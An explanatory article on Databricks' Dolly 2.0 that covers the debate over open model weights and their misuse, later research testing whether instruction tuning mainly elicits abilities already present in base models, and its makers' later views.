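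Conover also argued that openness would help people find faults in AI systems. He cited the open-source saying that with many eyes all bugs are shallow, and said that nobody yet knew what problems these systems would bring. He wanted specialists in ethics, bias, safety and security to be able to "take a hard look at how the actual thing is built." The alternative, he said, was a company telling the public that it had a team for that and asking for trust. Databricks made a similar case when it released Dolly 2.0. According to KMWorld's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0*, the company wanted a broad community to work on bias, accountability and AI safety, "rather than just a few large companies."

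The saying applies better to code than to weights. When Lee ran Dolly 2.0 on his Mac, it produced nonsense characters, and he traced the problem to a bug in PyTorch, a free software library. He had a fix ready, but other developers had already fixed it. Nobody can find and correct a fault by reading through the model's twelve billion parameters. Outsiders can instead examine the training examples, test the model as often as they like, and retrain it with changes. For this work, the data is at least as important as the weights. People translated the Dolly 2.0 dataset into Spanish and Japanese within 24 hours of its release, which Conover said was only possible because it was open.

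Databricks also had a platform to sell. When a Latent Space host suggested that Dolly was partly an advertisement, Conover said it was "probably less about advertising" and more about showing other teams how to build such models. But he also described the company's open-source releases as "both good business and it's good for the community." Ghodsi was more direct, telling SiliconANGLE, "Of course, we hope people will train their models on Databricks," while noting that they could use the models and data elsewhere. The company did not depend on the success of open models, since, as Lee pointed out, its customers could also call OpenAI's models from inside the platform.

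### Misuse, and weights that nobody can recall

Cheap training also helps spammers and fraudsters, who can tune a base model on scam messages as easily as a company can tune one on its support tickets. Dolly's noncommercial licence offered little protection against this, because it deterred the companies Databricks wanted to reach but not people already prepared to break the law.

A provider that keeps its model's weights private can watch for abuse, close accounts, or change the model for everyone at once. Databricks could do none of this for a copy of Dolly on someone else's computer. It has since asked visitors to Dolly's download page to try Dolly 2.0 instead, but the page later showed 2,413 downloads of the old model in one month. Taking the page down would not delete the copies people already had. This also limits Conover's argument that many outsiders can examine an open model for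 faults, because even if they find a dangerous one and the developer publishes a corrected model, anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it.

Conover raised a related worry on Latent Space, though he did not address this objection. He expected people would soon be able to talk to convincing imitations of those around them, built from what those people had written at work or online, and he doubted that society had good ways to adapt. He did not connect this with open models, but imitating one person's writing is a natural use for cheap fine-tuning, and open weights allow someone to do it without anyone else knowing.

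Ghodsi responded forcefully to the misuse objection. In Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak*, an account of a conference in November 2023, he called limits on open models a "horrible, horrendous" idea that would "put a stop to all innovation." He argued that open research was critical because it was still unclear how many AI models work. That uncertainty is a good reason to let researchers study models, but it does not show that everyone needs the weights. Naveen Rao, founder of MosaicML, which Databricks had bought that year for $1.3 billion, added that cost alone would hold off any existential risk for a long time and that the focus should be on present threats such as disinformation.

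Dolly probably added little risk. GPT-J had been public for almost two years, and Dolly made too many mistakes to help much with anything difficult, though mistakes matter less in spam than in most honest work. The objection becomes stronger as base models improve, and Dolly is evidence against Rao's point about cost. A powerful base model is expensive to build, but only its developer pays for that. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them to follow instructions for about the price of Dolly's training.

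## Tests of Dolly's claim, May 2023 to 2026

Databricks based its claim about instruction data on one base model and a handful of published responses. From May 2023 on, other researchers ran larger experiments on the same ideas with other base models. The claim has three parts, which need different evidence:

- A base model can already follow instructions, although it rarely does so.
- A small set of examples brings this ability out.
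- Such examples explain most of the quality of models like ChatGPT.

Conover and colleagues did not separate these parts of the claim, and their post was inconsistent about whether GPT-J had the ability. A base model might have the ability but need millions of examples to show it. Or a few examples might get a model to answer requests without making it nearly as good as ChatGPT.

### A thousand examples

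Two months after Dolly, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in its initial training, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a model on 1,000 requests with answers. Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction supplied 750, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing set of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the researchers kept the answers close to the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they took only well-rated answers of moderate length and dropped any in the first person. They then fine-tuned the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion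 parameters, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, Google Bard's in 58% and GPT-4's in 43%. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, the data behind Dolly. The raters tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on about a fiftieth as many examples, carefully chosen.

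Further experiments used the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is close in size to GPT-J. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average by half a point, and varied questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform how-to titles. Using up to 16 times as much data from the same source did not help. The small model could learn from 1,000 examples, but training was more stable with at least 2,000. For a model of this size, Databricks' untested figure of a few thousand examples now looks about right.

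LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange. It failed in 15 of 42 turns, but in only 1 of 46 after the researchers added 30 sample conversations and retrained it. Thirty examples are very few for teaching a model to converse, so the base model probably had most of the ability already.

The results apply less directly to GPT-J, which was about a tenth the size of the LLaMA model used for LIMA and was trained on far less text. Even for LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that six of the 50 responses they checked themselves did not do what the prompt required, though half were excellent.

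### Instruction following with little or no training

If fine-tuning mainly changes the format, a tuned model and its base model should agree on most of the words in a response. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model the request and the response so far and checked which token it would have chosen next.

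With the seven-billion-parameter models, the base model's first choice matched the actual token 77.7% of the time, and its top three choices included the actual token 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However," "Thank" and "sorry." When a response named the smallest dog breed, the base model's first choice was already "Chihuahua."

This method somewhat overstates the base model's ability, because at every step the base model is given a good response that the tuned model has already begun. Any two competent models will also agree on many small words. But the gap between the models was largest at the start of a response and shrank quickly, which suggests that the base model mostly needs help with the beginning.

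Lin and colleagues then tried to give that help without training. Their method, URIAL, adds a 1,011-token prompt before each request, with a short description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and the table gives the averages.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
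|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, the two stronger base models did better than their developers' tuned versions, while the small Llama 2 did slightly worse than its tuned version. Lin and colleagues still recommended tuning for some tasks, such as coding. GPT-J is older and weaker than all three, so a prompt would probably have helped it a good deal but would have been a weaker substitute for fine-tuning. Databricks made its comparison without such a prompt, so it probably overstates how much the Alpaca data added.

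In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used weaker and stranger training data to see how much a model needs in order to follow instructions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned base models on LIMA's responses with the requests deleted, so the models never saw which response belonged to which request. This raised only p(y), the probability of a response y on its own, whereas ordinary instruction tuning raises p(y | x), the probability of y given its request x. In other experiments, they kept the requests but used a single kind of task, such as writing a poem from its title.

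They compared each model with an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model on a wide range of requests. An AI judge chose the better response, with a correction for length. A model as good as the ordinary version would win 50% of the time. OLMo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Training data | Llama 2, 7 billion | OLMo, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
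| Responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training without the requests worked nearly as well as ordinary instruction tuning, so the base models must already have been able to roughly match responses to requests. Hewitt and colleagues confirmed this by taking pairs of requests and comparing the probabilities of their responses. The base Llama 2 gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. A base model can therefore rank the right response above a wrong one and still write something else, such as another exam question, because it gives that a higher probability than either response.

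A model tuned only on poems would also write an ordinary recipe when asked for one. The researchers even got some instruction following with no training at all, by multiplying the base model's probability for each token by one from a few handwritten rules:

p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × p_rules(token)

The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the response, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of its comparisons. The rule about endings resembles what Dolly learned from the end marker in its training examples.

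A win rate near 24% still means clearly worse responses than instruction tuning gives, and the chess games barely helped. Another complication is that developers now often include instruction examples in a base model's pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo partly because its makers had not done so on purpose. GPT-J is also useful evidence because its training text, the Pile, is almost two years older than ChatGPT and cannot contain ChatGPT conversations. The Pile does include questions and answers from Stack Exchange, though, and GPT-J may well have learned from them how a response relates to a request. That would explain why one epoch on the Alpaca data changed its behavior so much.

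### Style and knowledge

The part of the claim about ChatGPT's quality has held up much less well. In the same month as LIMA, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a weaker model can catch up with ChatGPT by training on its outputs. The researchers trained GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online.

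The tuned models looked excellent at first. They stayed on task, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as good as or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then ran tests with definite answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31. The last column is for models tuned on about 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered.

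| Base model | Before tuning | After general conversations | After factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Tuning on the general conversations made the models sound like ChatGPT but lowered their scores. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned model 81%. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, a tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters without the expertise or time to check such answers had rewarded their style.

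Part of the drop may come from the test, which counts only exact answers and can penalize conversational ones. The researchers thought this kind of mismatch between conversational training and the tests was the likely cause. But training on more conversations did not help on the tests of general knowledge and coding either, whereas using a larger base model did. They concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models. Conover and colleagues had suggested nearly the reverse about the source of ChatGPT's gains.

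These results also make LIMA harder to judge, since its main comparisons relied on crowd workers' preferences. GPT-2, which is about a quarter of GPT-J's size and two years older, also learned to stay on task, so Dolly's basic success did not depend on anything special about GPT-J. Gudibande and colleagues would have predicted Dolly's nearly flat benchmark scores and its confident mistakes.

The experiment does not show how much of ChatGPT's quality came from its base model, because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning and far more feedback. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried such methods. Their evidence suggests that a modest set of copied examples cannot replace all of this.

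### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

The factual questions in the last column did raise the scores, so the right examples can improve more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar result for reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school math problems or questions that take several steps to answer. The copies trained on a single task did far better on that task than the copy trained on LIMA's examples.

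Other critics looked at the amount of data. If the base model already has the ability, a little fine-tuning should bring out nearly all of it, and more should add almost nothing. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), work by Lambert and others found that performance on many tasks leveled off only after much more training. In LIMA, by contrast, helpfulness ratings leveled off early.

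The same paper also attributes the dispute partly to vague words like "knowledge" and "capabilities." It proposes measuring how long a program must be to reach a given performance on a task when it can use the model. A short program means that the model lacked little. In tests with two recent open model families, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, the programs needed to reach the same strong performance were much shorter after the later training than before it. That training had made an existing ability much easier to reach. By this measure, Dolly's fine-tuning added at most the training code and the 52,000 examples, because a program containing both could rebuild Dolly from GPT-J.

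*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is not always more likely than fine-tuning to create new abilities, even though it has the model learn from its own attempts instead of copying examples. Fine-tuning can pass on behavior the model would not have produced by itself, if the examples are good enough. Reinforcement learning may only strengthen behavior the model already shows, especially if a penalty keeps it close to where it started, as in InstructGPT.

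The mathematics of that penalty explains why. If r is the reward for a response and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would then solve it about 96% of the time. One that solves it once in a billion attempts would succeed only about once in 45,000. In practice it might not improve at all, because it would probably never produce a correct solution and earn the reward.

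In the first case the model could already solve the problem, so this counts as elicitation, but the difference to a user is enormous. Whether training elicits an ability or creates it therefore depends partly on how rare the behavior was beforehand. The formula also suggests reinforcement learning would have helped GPT-J less than it would help a modern base model, because a weak model produces fewer correct solutions to learn from.

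Matei Zaharia, a co-founder of Databricks and co-author of the Dolly post, described this effect of better base models in Latent Space's *Why the Frontier Ecosystem must be Open* (2026). He said that smarter base models are easier to customize because they make better attempts during reinforcement learning. He also said that in some Databricks projects, an open model generates its own training tasks, learns from them, and then beats leading proprietary models at a particular task. He did not name the task or give scores. If his account is right, an open model can get much better at a narrow job without copying a stronger model, whereas Dolly had copied one through the Alpaca data.

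### Later views from Dolly's makers

Conover left Databricks and founded Brightwave, which makes an AI research assistant for investment professionals. In June 2024 he returned to the Latent Space podcast, where the host remembered Dolly as the best open-source model of its time. Conover disagreed, saying it had never been state of the art but had "demonstrated something that was not obvious to many people at the time."

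He thought companies had less and less reason to train their own base models. An ordinary one might cost $5 million to $40 million, and the leading models were becoming more alike, probably because their developers trained them on much of the same text. He saw a better opportunity in new tuning data that would "elicit new behaviors from these models." Testing such data had also become much cheaper over the previous year, so more people could learn how changing the examples affects the model.

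Conover kept the practical side of Dolly's claim but now gave base models more credit than the release post had, noting that the same model design could perform substantially better after training on much more text. At Brightwave, he used fine-tuning to get a specific, repeatable behavior and supplied the facts by retrieving documents for the model to read, which fits what Gudibande and colleagues had found. He had no strong opinion on how much new information fine-tuning could add.

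By 2025 Conover was describing Dolly only in terms of elicitation. In *Trust, but Verify*, a talk at the AI Engineer Summit, Conover (2025) called it "one of the earlier models to demonstrate the power of instruction tuning" for eliciting instruction following. He also described the limits of training on examples. Even OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, usually wrote no more than 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, which he attributed to the length of the responses in its training data. He said few examples showed a model how to combine facts from many documents, because people find such work hard to write. For research agents, he expected the best systems to use reinforcement learning over whole sequences of searches and other actions, so that a model could learn to take a step that looks poor by itself but leads to a better final answer. He called this an open research problem.

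In May 2026 Conover spoke at a press conference at Web Summit in Vancouver. The transcript is in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), a post on apenwarr.ca, the blog of another speaker, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale. Conover expected open models to compete strongly on price and speed, since people would soon run many AI agents at once. He said that switching between models cost very little and that his company, Brightwave, could use whichever was best for a job. According to an AI-written summary of his talk at the same event, Web Summit's *Why open source will win the agent era* (2026), he placed open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In 2023 he and his co-authors had argued that most users should own their models. Brightwave now treats models as interchangeable, although he still considers open ones important because they push prices down.

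Databricks has also moved away from general-purpose models. It released a large open one, DBRX, but Zaharia told Latent Space that many others would release such models and that much of the recipe was more computing power. The company now focuses on agents that work with customers' data and on specialized models, including one that reads PDFs and other documents. He estimated that this model was about 100 times cheaper than leading general models and also more accurate. But building it took an expert researcher, and Databricks still offered custom reinforcement learning only to preview customers. Zaharia expected customization to keep getting easier but left open when anyone could do it just by describing a task.
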